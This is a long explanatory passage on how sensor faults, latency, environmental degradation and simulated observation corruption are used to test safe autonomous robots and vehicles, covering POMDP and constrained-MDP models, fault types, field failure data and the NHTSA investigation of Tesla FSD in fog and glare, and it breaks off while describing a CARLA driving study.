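# Sensor failure and severe observation corruption as tests of safe autonomous agents: what counts as a realistic disturbance

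## What is observation corruption, and why test safe agents with it?

Observation corruption is any change that makes the sensor data reaching an autonomous agent differ from what a healthy sensor in clear conditions would deliver. An autonomous agent is a machine, such as a warehouse robot or a driverless car, that chooses its own actions based on those data. Low sun can wash out its camera image, and a distance sensor with a loose cable can keep repeating its last reading. Researchers also corrupt data on purpose, mostly in simulation, to test whether an agent that stays safe on good data stays safe on bad data. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) explain that simulation is needed because these systems require rigorous testing before deployment, and real-world testing can be too dangerous during development.

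### From a wrong reading to a collision

The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* (artint.info) describes an agent as a body and a controller. Sensors in the body turn light, sound or contact into data. The controller turns the data into commands, and actuators such as motors turn the commands into movement. Movement changes the surroundings or the agent's place in them, and the loop starts again with new data. The observation is the data that arrive at one time step. The state is the true condition of the world at that moment, including the positions of the agent and every obstacle. A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions.

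*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) simulates a robot simple enough to show how this loop goes wrong. The robot is a disc with a radius of 0.3 metres that crosses a map of half-metre cells, one cell at a time. For each cell in view, the sensor returns +1 if an obstacle fills the cell or −1 if the cell is free, plus random error centred on zero. When the error has a standard deviation of 0.9, the middle of the three values simulated, about 13 in 100 readings from an occupied cell fall below zero, which wrongly suggests that the cell is free. A policy that enters any cell with a negative reading would hit the obstacle on those 13 occasions and stop correctly on the other 87, and only the sensor error would differ between the two cases.

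In the 324 test missions, the map never changed and the robot's position and movements were exact, so only the readings could be wrong. When the robot scanned once at each position, it collided in 8.64% of missions. Two scans per position reduced that to 1.23%. With four scans per position there were no collisions, but the robot made more than four times as many scans per mission.

### The partially observable decision process

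The standard mathematical description of an agent that cannot see the state directly is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with an office robot whose readings in a corridor sometimes match those of a corner. A POMDP has these parts:

- S, the set of possible states, and A, the set of possible actions
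- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward, a number that scores progress on the task
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Because the agent has no direct access to the state, it keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

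b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues has a robot in a row of four cells, with the goal in the third. The robot can detect the goal, but the other three cells look alike, and it starts by assigning each of them a probability of one third. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, it stays where it is. If the robot tries to move east and then does not detect the goal, its probabilities for the four cells, from west to east, become 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

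Now suppose the goal detector has failed and always returns "no goal". The update produces the same four numbers, with zero on the goal cell, although the robot has a one-in-three chance of being there. This calculation would be correct for a working sensor, but O no longer describes the robot's sensor. So an agent that reasons carefully about uncertainty can still be certain and wrong if its sensor model leaves out the corruption.

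### Reward, cost and the cost limit

A POMDP has one score, the reward. Safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error under safety constraints, adds a second. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, use the common framework for this, the constrained Markov decision process. It contains a reward r and a cost c, a penalty for violating a safety constraint. It also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which gives later steps less weight. For a policy π, let V_r(π) be the expected discounted sum of rewards over a run and V_c(π) the expected discounted sum of costs. The task is then:

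maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

where κ is the cost limit. For a driverless car, the reward might measure how fast it reaches the destination, and the cost might count collisions. With a single combined score, enough speed could pay for a crash. The basic form of this process assumes that the agent sees the true state, and a robot with imperfect sensors needs both descriptions at once.

The limit κ applies to the average cost over many runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash on some of them. According to *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the cost is typically a collision indicator, and the constraint includes clearance only if the designer adds it. With a collision indicator, passing a pedestrian at two centimetres has the same cost as passing at two metres. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement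 Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) notes that episode cost is the violation rate per step times the number of steps, so a corruption that ends the run early can lower the total while doing more damage. For example, a robot that violates its constraint on 100 of 1,000 steps has a cost of 100, while one that violates it on half its steps and overturns at step 60 has a cost of 30.

Liu and colleagues also give the most direct reason to test safe agents in particular. Many safe-learning methods satisfy their constraints very well in noise-free simulation. Usually, however, some unsafe policy would earn more reward than the best safe one. Liu and colleagues prove, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that the best safe policy then has an expected cost of exactly κ, the limit, so any corruption that raises its expected cost at all makes it unsafe. A trained policy only approximates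 this optimum, so its slack has to be measured.

### What the corruption changes

Write oₜ for the observation that a healthy sensor in clear conditions would deliver at time t, and ν for the corruption. One step of the loop becomes:

õₜ = ν(oₜ), then aₜ ~ π(· | õₜ), then sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The policy chooses its action based on the corrupted observation õₜ, but the transition probabilities p for the next state depend on the true state sₜ and that action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020) defines the problem this way and distinguishes it from a game in which an opponent can change the true state. Robust Gymnasium, a software package for testing learned policies, uses the same setup, with a module called the *Observation Disruptor* between the environment and the agent.

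Corrupting an observation therefore doesn't change the world at that moment, and the cost still depends on what really happens in the world. The corruption affects the world one step later, through the agent's action, and its effects then accumulate. For example, a wrong turn takes the robot to a place it would otherwise never have entered, where it receives new observations. A frozen or delayed sensor returns old data, so the formula must be extended to let ν take earlier observations as input along with the present one.

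### Four sources of corruption

Sensor noise is the random error that a healthy sensor always has. Manufacturers state it in the datasheet, or engineers measure it by calibration. Korchi and Waga's robot had no sensor disturbance worse than this in its 324 missions.

A sensor fault is a malfunction of the sensor or its data link, such as a frozen value or a dropout. In environmental degradation, the sensor works, but the surroundings hide or distort the information. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes an example of this degradation on a real wheeled robot with an infrared depth camera. Strong illumination or infrared interference degraded the depth readings and made the robot's estimate of its own motion unstable.

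*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) follows the road-vehicle standards in separating malfunctions from conditions such as weather and glare. Hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctioning electronics. Weather and glare fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that perform inadequately without having broken. The paper still calls both "faults", as much of the perception literature does. For testing, it is better to reserve the word for malfunctions, because the source of the corruption determines how long it lasts and what else it affects. Fog affects every camera on the vehicle until the weather changes, whereas a cracked lens affects one camera until somebody replaces it. A single white frame is not enough to identify the cause, and causes can also combine, which the paper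 treats as a separate category.

In a deliberate attack, a person or program chooses the corruption to do harm, usually within a fixed size limit. Attacks differ mathematically from the other sources of corruption. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) explains that any fixed corruption rule, even a random one, leaves the agent with an ordinary POMDP, because the rule becomes part of O. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) points out that an attacker does not fit this form, because the observation probabilities then depend on the attacker's own policy. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a lens fogs up, but such records are much less useful for predicting an opponent who adapts.

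### The dimensions of a disturbance

A disturbance from any source has a severity, which is how strongly it alters an observation, and a proportion, which is the share of observations in an episode that it alters. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately for an agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Across 192 settings of a four-lane driving task, raising the proportion generally did more harm than raising the severity. This finding is only suggestive, because it rests on the shape of the performance surfaces and depends on how the severity scale divides its range, and because the CARLA results measure reward, not cost.

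The proportion of corrupted frames doesn't show how long each disturbance lasts. *NeuRIO* (2026), a system that estimates how robots move relative to one another, trains on simulated disturbances that start at a rate λ and last for a mean time τ. In the long run, such a disturbance is present for a share λτ / (1 + λτ) of the time, so long, rare disturbances can have the same share as short, frequent ones. Suppose a robot moves at one metre per second with a camera that delivers ten frames a second. Ten-second dropouts with an average of 90 seconds between them corrupt 10% of frames, as do single-frame dropouts with an average of nine good frames between them. But the robot travels ten metres blind during each long dropout and only ten centimetres during each short one. Durations also vary widely in the earlier work that *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) draws on,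 which includes both spikes of one time step and noise injected for more than six hours.

Errors are correlated in time when an error at one step makes a similar error likely at the next. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot planning from camera images, one condition drops each new frame with 40% probability. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing any given five consecutive frames is about 1%, whereas a loose connector can easily cause such a loss. The same study also simulates water drops that stay in place on the lens for the whole episode. Robust Gymnasium's sample code adds noise at every nth step, so it never corrupts two consecutive observations when n is greater than one.

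Whether redundancy helps depends on how many sensors are affected. Zollicoffer and colleagues let up to five sensors fail but always left at least one intact. Several of their "sensors" were overhead views drawn by the simulator, which real cars don't have. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that infer one quantity from other sensors' readings, corrupts one sensor at a time and leaves correlated failures to later work. Neither design covers a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or corrupts all the sensors together.

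Exposure is how often, and for how long, the disturbance occurs in operation. Unlike the other dimensions, it depends on where the robot works. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) represents exposure as a probability distribution over disturbances, which testers typically build from real-world data or expert knowledge. A policy that causes one collision per 100 hours of dense fog would cause two a year on a quayside with 200 hours of dense fog a year, but none in a warehouse, where there is no fog.

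### Three senses of "realistic"

A disturbance can be realistic because it is physically possible, because it is frequent, or because it makes the agent behave as it would under the real condition. Corso and colleagues' survey separates possibility from frequency, since likelihood can be ignored when searching for any disturbance that causes a failure, but not when estimating how often the system will fail. A camera could deliver pure white images for an entire trip, but this would be very rare on most indoor robots.

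Computer engineers used the behavioural sense earlier. In *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003) disturbed a fault-tolerant computer with heavy-ion radiation, faults forced onto circuit pins, electromagnetic interference and altered machine code. They argue that comparing the errors that injected faults produce is more practical than judging whether the faults themselves are plausible, as testers usually do. They concede that a comparison with real faults would be more convincing in principle, but data on real faults are hard to collect. If two techniques lead to similar behaviour, testers can use the more convenient one.

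By that standard, a program that overwrites a camera image with an old frame is a good stand-in for a frozen camera, even though no hardware has failed. Whether the two are equivalent depends on the agent. A real frozen camera may also stop updating its time stamps, and an agent that checks them would then respond to the real fault but miss the simulated one.

Noise of a common type and the correct size can still fail the behavioural test. In Korchi and Waga's main experiment, where errors were independent, the robot that took four scans per position completed all 108 missions at the highest noise level. They then kept the noise scale the same but gave each cell a persistent bias, so averaging repeated scans no longer removed the error. The same robot completed 30 of 54 missions and collided in seven. A second robot, which moved only after accumulating enough evidence that the way was free,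 had also completed all 108 missions under independent noise. With the bias, it never collided but completed no missions.

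## How do the sensors of real robots go wrong?

The persistent bias that made Korchi and Waga's robots fail is common in real hardware. Even a working sensor makes errors that carry over from one reading to the next. Malfunctions, unreliable data links and bad weather add more errors.

### Noise in healthy sensors

Most mobile robots carry an inertial sensor, which combines gyroscopes that measure turning speed with accelerometers that measure acceleration. The usual model of a gyroscope reading is:

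ω̃(t) = ω(t) + b(t) + n(t)

Here ω is the true turning speed. The white noise n is random error that is independent from one moment to the next. The bias b is an offset that drifts slowly, often as the chip warms up. A robot estimates its heading by summing the readings over time. White noise partly cancels in the sum, so the heading error it causes grows with the square root of time, while the error from a constant bias grows in proportion to time.

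A small, cheap gyroscope chip could plausibly have white noise of 0.01 degrees per second per root hertz (the unit for noise relative to bandwidth) and a bias of 0.01 degrees per second after calibration. After one minute, the noise typically causes a heading error of 0.08 degrees, and the bias causes an error of 0.6 degrees. After an hour, the errors are 0.6 and 36 degrees. Accelerometers are harder to use because the robot must sum their readings twice to get a position. An uncorrected bias of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

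Engineers separate these errors with the Allan variance. They leave the sensor still for several hours, cut the recording into consecutive windows of length τ, and average the readings in each window. They then compute:

σ²(τ) = ½ · mean of (ȳₖ₊₁ − ȳₖ)²

where ȳₖ is the average of window k, and repeat this for windows from a fraction of a second to many minutes. With short windows white noise dominates, and σ falls as 1/√τ because longer averaging removes more of it. The curve then flattens at a level called the bias instability, below which averaging no longer helps, and rises again as the bias wanders between windows. A simulator that adds only white noise reproduces the falling part of the curve and nothing else. The measurement is also a best case, since the sensor sits on a bench without the vibration and heat of a working robot.

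A lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. A timing error of a tenth of a nanosecond changes the distance by 1.5 centimetres, and range errors of a few centimetres are common. Missing returns do more harm. Black surfaces absorb the pulse, glass lets it through and polished metal reflects it away from the sensor. In each case the lidar receives nothing, just as it does from open space. A common model therefore treats a reading z, when the true distance is z*, as a mixture:

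p(z | z*) = w₁ N(z; z*, σ²) + w₂ p_short(z) + w₃ p_miss(z) + w₄ p_random(z)

The model is a weighted sum of four terms, with weights that add up to one. The first term is the ordinary bell-shaped error in the measured range. The second, p_short, covers pulses that return early from something in front of the expected surface, such as a passer-by. p_miss covers missing returns, which are recorded at the maximum range, and p_random spreads unexplained readings evenly over the sensor's range. Many simulations keep only the first term, so the simulated sensor always detects the wall. Even the full model usually treats the beams as independent, whereas a glass door makes nearly the same beams fail to return on every scan.

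Stereo depth cameras find distance by comparing two images taken a short way apart. A nearby point shifts more between the images than a distant one. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the lenses and d the shift in pixels, then the distance is Z = fB/d, and a small error δd in the shift causes a distance error of about:

δZ ≈ Z² · δd / (fB)

A stereo camera's depth error grows with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a baseline of 5 centimetres and a matching error of a tenth of a pixel, the depth error is about 3 millimetres at one metre, 5 centimetres at four metres and 21 centimetres at eight. Adding the same noise to every depth pixel therefore adds too much near the robot, too little far away, or both. In ordinary images, noise depends on brightness. A pixel that collects N photons has a random error of about √N photons, which is 1% of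 the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100, so dark scenes are relatively noisier.

Wheel encoders count rotations very accurately, but the count gives the correct distance only if the wheels roll without slipping. Suppose a robot has two driven wheels half a metre apart, and one of them slips by 1% over ten metres. The encoder overstates that wheel's travel by ten centimetres, which puts the robot's estimated heading off by about 11 degrees and its estimated position off by about a metre sideways. The slip continues for as long as the robot is on a wet floor or loose carpet.

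An ordinary satellite receiver under an open sky usually finds its position to within a few metres, and correction signals can reduce the error to centimetres. The position error is roughly the error in the measured distance to each satellite multiplied by a factor that depends on where the satellites are. If the distance error is one metre, the position might be off by one metre when the satellites are spread across the sky, and by five metres when tall buildings block all but a strip of sky. Signals that bounce off a building travel further and can add much larger errors. A parked robot may get the same false position for minutes, so averaging over a few seconds doesn't help. The receiver has not failed, and neither has the encoder on a slipping wheel, so these are borderline cases between sensor noise and environmental degradation.

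### Types of sensor fault

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* bases its simulated faults on two earlier classifications. Balaban and colleagues traced the physical failure mechanisms of eight sensor types, including thermocouples, strain gauges and Hall-effect sensors, and sorted the results into bias, drift, scaling, noise and hard faults. Jesus and colleagues studied wireless sensor networks and listed offset, drift, crash, trimming, outliers and noise. Merging the two lists gives seven fault types.

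| Fault | What the output does | Example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Stays a fixed amount away from the truth | A badly zeroed gyroscope reports a slow turn while the robot stands still |
| Drift | Moves further from the truth over time | An accelerometer's offset grows as its housing heats up |
| Scaling | Is wrong by a constant factor | A worn tyre makes the wheel odometer overstate distance |
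| Excess noise | Scatters more than a healthy sensor's output | A motor interferes with a cable that has lost its shielding |
| Stuck value | Repeats one number whatever happens | A broken encoder reports zero speed |
| Outliers | Jumps briefly to wild values | An ultrasonic sensor picks up another robot's pulse |
| Saturation, or trimming | Stops at a limit | A hard landing exceeds an accelerometer's range |

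Balaban and colleagues' categories depend more on how a sensor works than on where engineers use it. A Hall-effect sensor, which responds to magnetic fields, should therefore fail in much the same ways in a robot's wheel as in a factory. But none of their eight sensor types is a camera, a lidar or a satellite receiver. For a camera, the closest equivalent of a stuck value is a frozen image, and saturation corresponds to fully white pixels. Other camera faults, such as a cracked lens or a dead block of pixels, have no good equivalent. They destroy part of the image and leave the rest intact, so the harm depends on whether something important, such as a pedestrian, is in the missing part.

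One physical cause can also produce several types of fault in turn. Water in a connector may first add noise, then cause occasional outliers, and finally leave the reading stuck. A test with only one fault type per episode would miss this sequence and give the agent no chance to act on the early signs.

### Faults between the sensor and the policy

Even when a sensor works perfectly, the policy can receive bad data because of latency, the delay between a measurement and its use. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of robots that share what they learn, reports timings from a 96-robot run in which the policy ran in a remote computing cluster. About 95% of the operations that carried observations to the policy finished within 20 milliseconds. Of the operations that delivered actions back to the robots, 83% took between 200 and 250 milliseconds, and fewer than 1% took longer than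 a second. These times include waiting for computation as well as transmission. In 250 milliseconds, a camera running at 30 frames a second captures seven or eight frames, and a robot driving at two metres per second travels half a metre.

A frozen frame is an old image that the software delivers again as if it were new, and a dropped frame never arrives. An agent can detect a dropped frame with a timer, but to detect a frozen one it needs a time stamp, a frame counter or a comparison between images. *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged inspection robot whose operators twice had to restart the camera driver, the program that reads images from the camera.

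The three cameras in the same robot's sensor unit share a clock, and the software corrects each lidar sweep for the robot's jerky movement during the sweep. Without a shared clock, sensors can give conflicting readings even when each one is correct. If a robot turns at 90 degrees per second and its camera images carry time stamps 50 milliseconds late, an object in the image will appear 4.5 degrees away from its position in the lidar data, which is nearly 80 centimetres at a distance of ten metres.

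Shifted calibration has a similar effect but doesn't depend on movement. A robot combines data from two sensors using stored values for each one's position and orientation. If a knock turns the camera bracket by one degree, the camera and lidar will give positions 35 centimetres apart for an object 20 metres away. The image stays sharp and the lidar distances stay correct, so a self-test of either sensor finds nothing wrong. Staniaszek and colleagues mounted their sensors rigidly in one casing, which let them move the unit between robots without recalibrating it.

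Software can also route data wrongly. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) analysed reports from dives of Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle. The software errors included duplicate processes that kept data from critical sensors from reaching the navigation system. The designers of the 96-robot system guarded against a subtler error. When a robot's control process crashes and restarts, an action computed from its old observation can still arrive. The robot would then act on outdated information, and no error message would appear. Each process therefore has its own identity, and a new process discards any reply meant for its predecessor.

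### Faults that last, look plausible and spread

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* argues that real sensor failures are rarely as simple as added Gaussian noise or a complete loss of signal. They are often correlated in time, and a corrupted reading may be systematically misleading yet stay within the valid physical range. The benchmark doesn't measure how common such failures are, but the field reports describe several mechanisms that cause them.

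Faults persist because their causes do. A loose plug stays loose, and heat takes time to build up and disperse. On Staniaszek and colleagues' robot, a bug in the localisation software appeared only after long periods of operation, when the processor had heated up and slowed down. Interventions also tended to cluster, which the team attributed to configuration or hardware problems that caused repeated failures. Intermittent faults need not be random. Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of two sonar sensors that interfere with each other on a fixed clock cycle.

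A wrong reading is harder to detect when it is plausible. If a range sensor that normally reads between 0.1 and 10 metres returns 47, the software can reject the reading. If the sensor sticks at 3.2 metres, every reading passes the range check. A better check compares the reading with the robot's motion. For example, the measured distance should shrink as a robot drives towards a wall. But a healthy sensor pointing sideways at a long wall also returns a nearly constant distance, and the check doesn't work when the robot is parked. In one case from *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, a constant offset on one of six body-worn sensors caused large errors in a model's heart-rate estimates, although the other five readings were clean.

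Faults spread because sensors share power supplies, clocks, computers, mountings and surroundings. Suppose two range sensors each fail for one hour in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors will be down at the same time for about one hour in a million. But if both draw power from a converter that fails for one hour in every 10,000, the converter alone disables both for 100 hours in a million. A second sensor on the same converter therefore adds much less safety than the calculation for independent failures suggests.

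The 96-robot run had a common-cause failure on a larger scale. A host computer ran out of memory and stopped four robots within two minutes of each other, and none of them returned before the run ended. Many robots run all their sensor drivers on one computer, so the same fault would disable every sensor on the robot.

### How often faults occur in the field

The best-known failure figures come from *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), which collected 44 representative failures from 13 studies of ground robots in search and rescue and urban military operations. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures of any kind, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common physical sources were control systems and effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or act. These figures are useful as history, but hardware and software have changed too much for them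 to describe a robot of 2026.

Newer studies don't provide a single replacement figure, partly because they count different things. Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed 445 Sentry dives and counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, including bad weather and human mistakes. They used two language models to sort the written dive reports. The models' detailed classifications matched in 68% of cases, and the researchers settled the rest by hand. Of the 445 dives, 192 (43%) had a failure event, but only 24 (5.4%) ended in an aborted mission. Over the roughly 5,400 hours the reports span, the vehicle's failure rate could therefore be quoted as one affected dive every 28 hours or one aborted mission every 225.

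Which hours are counted makes a similar difference. Staniaszek and colleagues ran their inspection robot for 49 days at a test facility in 2023 and for 35 days inside a fusion reactor hall in 2024. They report averages of 78 and 140 hours between interventions, leaving out minor ones. These averages appear to include nights and idle time, since 35 days contain 840 hours and the second deployment had six such interventions. The robot spent only 13 hours on missions in the first deployment and 19.5 in the second, so the 140-hour average is not evidence that it can drive for 140 hours without help. Counting only mission time, there was one intervention per hour in the first deployment and one every 3.25 hours in the second. Some interventions probably took place between missions, so these figures overstate how often the robot needed help during them.

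Developers' estimates of the time between failures vary just as widely. *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) reports a 2015 survey with 61 complete responses, mostly from university researchers. One group estimated minutes to a few hours, and another estimated days to weeks. Wienke and Wrede suspected that some respondents had included idle time despite instructions not to. Because the survey relied on memories and opinions, it cannot show which group was more accurate.

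The 96-robot run is the most detailed recent source on the causes of faults. It lasted one working day and recorded 30 fault incidents on 22 robots in 660 robot-hours of operation, or one for every 22 robot-hours. Computing or network problems started 19 of the incidents, and hardware faults of the chassis, joints, battery or sensors started nine. In the remaining two, a robot was not ready, for example because it was switched off. The median duration was 15 minutes for computing or network faults and eight minutes for hardware faults, although one hardware fault lasted 72 minutes. All the robots were the same model and worked indoors at tables, away from rain, dust and low sun, so the mix of causes may be very different for an outdoor vehicle.

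None of these studies gives a separate failure rate for sensors. In the 96-robot run, the nine hardware faults amount to one per 73 robot-hours, but the published breakdown doesn't separate sensors from joints and batteries. In one incident that clearly involved a sensor, a robot lost its link to the inertial sensor in its mobile base and went back to work after an 11-minute restart, though the cause could have been a cable or software fault. In Staniaszek and colleagues' first deployment, the two camera-driver restarts were among 13 interventions that were more than minor. Thierauf and Scheutz group flooded sensors with broken thrusters and lost power as hardware failures.

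Field logs also underreport small sensor faults, because operators log a fault when a robot stops, leaves its route or needs help. A camera that has shifted by one degree, or a gyroscope with a growing bias, may degrade thousands of observations without producing a log entry. The robot keeps working through such faults, and tests with corrupted observations are meant to cover them. Testers can therefore use field logs to estimate how often sensing fails outright, but the logs are a poor guide to how often it becomes slightly wrong.

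### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The most consequential public case of degraded sensing involves Tesla cars whose cameras were apparently working. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it observes the road only through cameras. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop the radar it had used as well, and it introduced software called the degradation detection system to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver.

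The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 based on four crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the CarComplaints article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By the time NHTSA finished the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. That day it moved the case to the second stage, an engineering analysis numbered EA26002 that covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the findings from the first stage.

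In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So the cameras provided too little information to find the hazard, and the software meant to detect this problem also failed to do so in time. Glare and dust can also affect several forward-facing cameras at once, and without radar FSD had no other kind of sensor to fall back on.

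Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the software update or which vehicles had it.

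A related NHTSA investigation concerned Summon, a feature that moves a Tesla through a car park while its owner watches on a phone. NHTSA identified two crashes in which snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. Summon did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit parked vehicles. The phone app showed the obstructed view in both cases, but neither user stopped the car. In January 2025, Tesla released software to improve the detection of blocked cameras.

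Nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a crash rate for FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA believes the count may be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The mileage needed to calculate a rate is also missing. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Those figures would give a rate per mile driven with FSD, but a rate for fog or glare would also require the miles driven in those conditions.

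In the letter, NHTSA also asked how long after an obscuring condition comes into view the software recognizes it, alerts the driver and hands over control. It asked how often the detection software raises false alarms and how often it misses real degradation. In 2024 Tesla had changed the alert for degraded driving from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asked for Tesla's reasons and any tests of the effect on drivers. The crash reports suggested that some drivers may not have known that conditions were beyond what FSD could handle, or that they had to step in.

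Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and the case was still open that autumn. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it while reporting that a Tesla had hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part. In its letter, NHTSA calls the failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver an "alleged defect".

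## How is severe corruption modelled in simulation?

Testers can simulate glare or a broken camera in two ways. They can change the simulated scene, for example by dimming a lamp, and let the simulator render the image as usual. Or they can render a clean image and alter its pixels afterwards. Most tests of severe corruption alter the pixels, because this takes only a few lines of code and works with any simulator. But such code usually has no information about what the pixels show, such as how far away an object is or whether its surface is shiny.

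### The usual operations

In the formulas below, x is a clean image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and x̃ is the image the agent receives.

Additive Gaussian noise adds a separate random number n, drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel:

x̃ = clip(x + σn, 0, 1)

Here σ sets the size of the noise, and "clip" cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. The formula represents the grain in a camera image taken in poor light. It leaves out how real grain varies with brightness, and how a camera in poor light keeps its shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. Its errors are independent from pixel to pixel, so a vision network can average much of the noise away. Averaging over 25 pixels reduces the typical error to a fifth of that in one pixel. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions,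 with σ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. Even the strongest setting typically moves a pixel by only 13 of the 255 steps between black and white.

Brightness jitter multiplies the image by a random contrast a and adds a random brightness b:

x̃ = clip(ax + b, 0, 1)

Changing an image's brightness in software represents a flickering lamp or an automatic exposure control that keeps overcorrecting. When a real camera overexposes a scene, it loses the detail in the brightest areas before any software receives the image, but darkening a clean image in software keeps that detail. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing the light in the simulated scene, so each surface brightens or darkens according to the renderer's lighting model.

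An occluding patch replaces part of the image with a fixed colour c. The mask m is 1 where the agent can still see and 0 under the patch:

x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·c

The patch represents mud, a leaf or a sticker on the lens. Dirt on a real lens is too close to be in focus, so it usually appears as a soft, partly transparent smear rather than a patch with a sharp edge.

Whole-frame whitening blends the image towards white, with s running from 0 to 1:

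x̃ = (1 − s)x + s

At s = 1 the frame is completely white, which is roughly what a camera records for a moment when a car leaves a dark tunnel, before the exposure adjusts. Low sun instead creates a bright disc surrounded by streaks and haze, and the exposure control may darken the rest of the scene, so a pedestrian near the sun can vanish while the road stays visible. A white frame is also much easier to detect than this kind of glare, because a program only has to check the average brightness. The Tesla cases involved partial losses of visibility that the detection software missed or caught too late.

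With stale frames, the agent receives an old observation in place of the present one:

õₜ = oₜ₋ₖ

Delaying camera images simulates a slow network, an overloaded computer or a frozen camera driver. Each image accurately shows an earlier moment, so image-quality checks don't detect the delay. Most simulations leave out the time stamps that could reveal it. They also tend to delay only one sensor, although an overloaded computer would probably delay several.

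Simulations usually remove a sensor by replacing its data with zeros, which represents a cut cable or a dead device. On a real robot, the driver may instead report an error or send nothing, and the software has to handle that. Zeros can also look like real data, since a joint angle of zero is an ordinary arm position and an all-black image looks like night. The test result therefore depends on the replacement value as well as the loss. In Chen and colleagues' test of missing proprioception (the robot's data on its own joints and gripper), the mildest level repeats the previous value 10% of the time, while the two stronger levels insert zeros 50% and 100% of the time. The step from mild to medium therefore changes both the kind of fault and its frequency.

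### Zollicoffer and colleagues' driving tests

Zollicoffer and colleagues combine most of these operations in experiments first released in 2025 and published in 2026. Their agents use DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that trains a network, called a world model, to predict what the agent will observe next. They propose rejecting inputs that differ too much from the prediction.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the agent had three tasks, involving a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. It had seven inputs: a lidar, a forward camera, a collision detector and four overhead maps. One map showed roads and vehicles, another added traffic lights and signs, a third showed the route's waypoints, and the fourth showed all of these. The team corrupted between zero and five inputs with Gaussian noise, glare, jitter or stale frames, without notifying the agent. Together with the three tasks, this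 gave 72 combinations.

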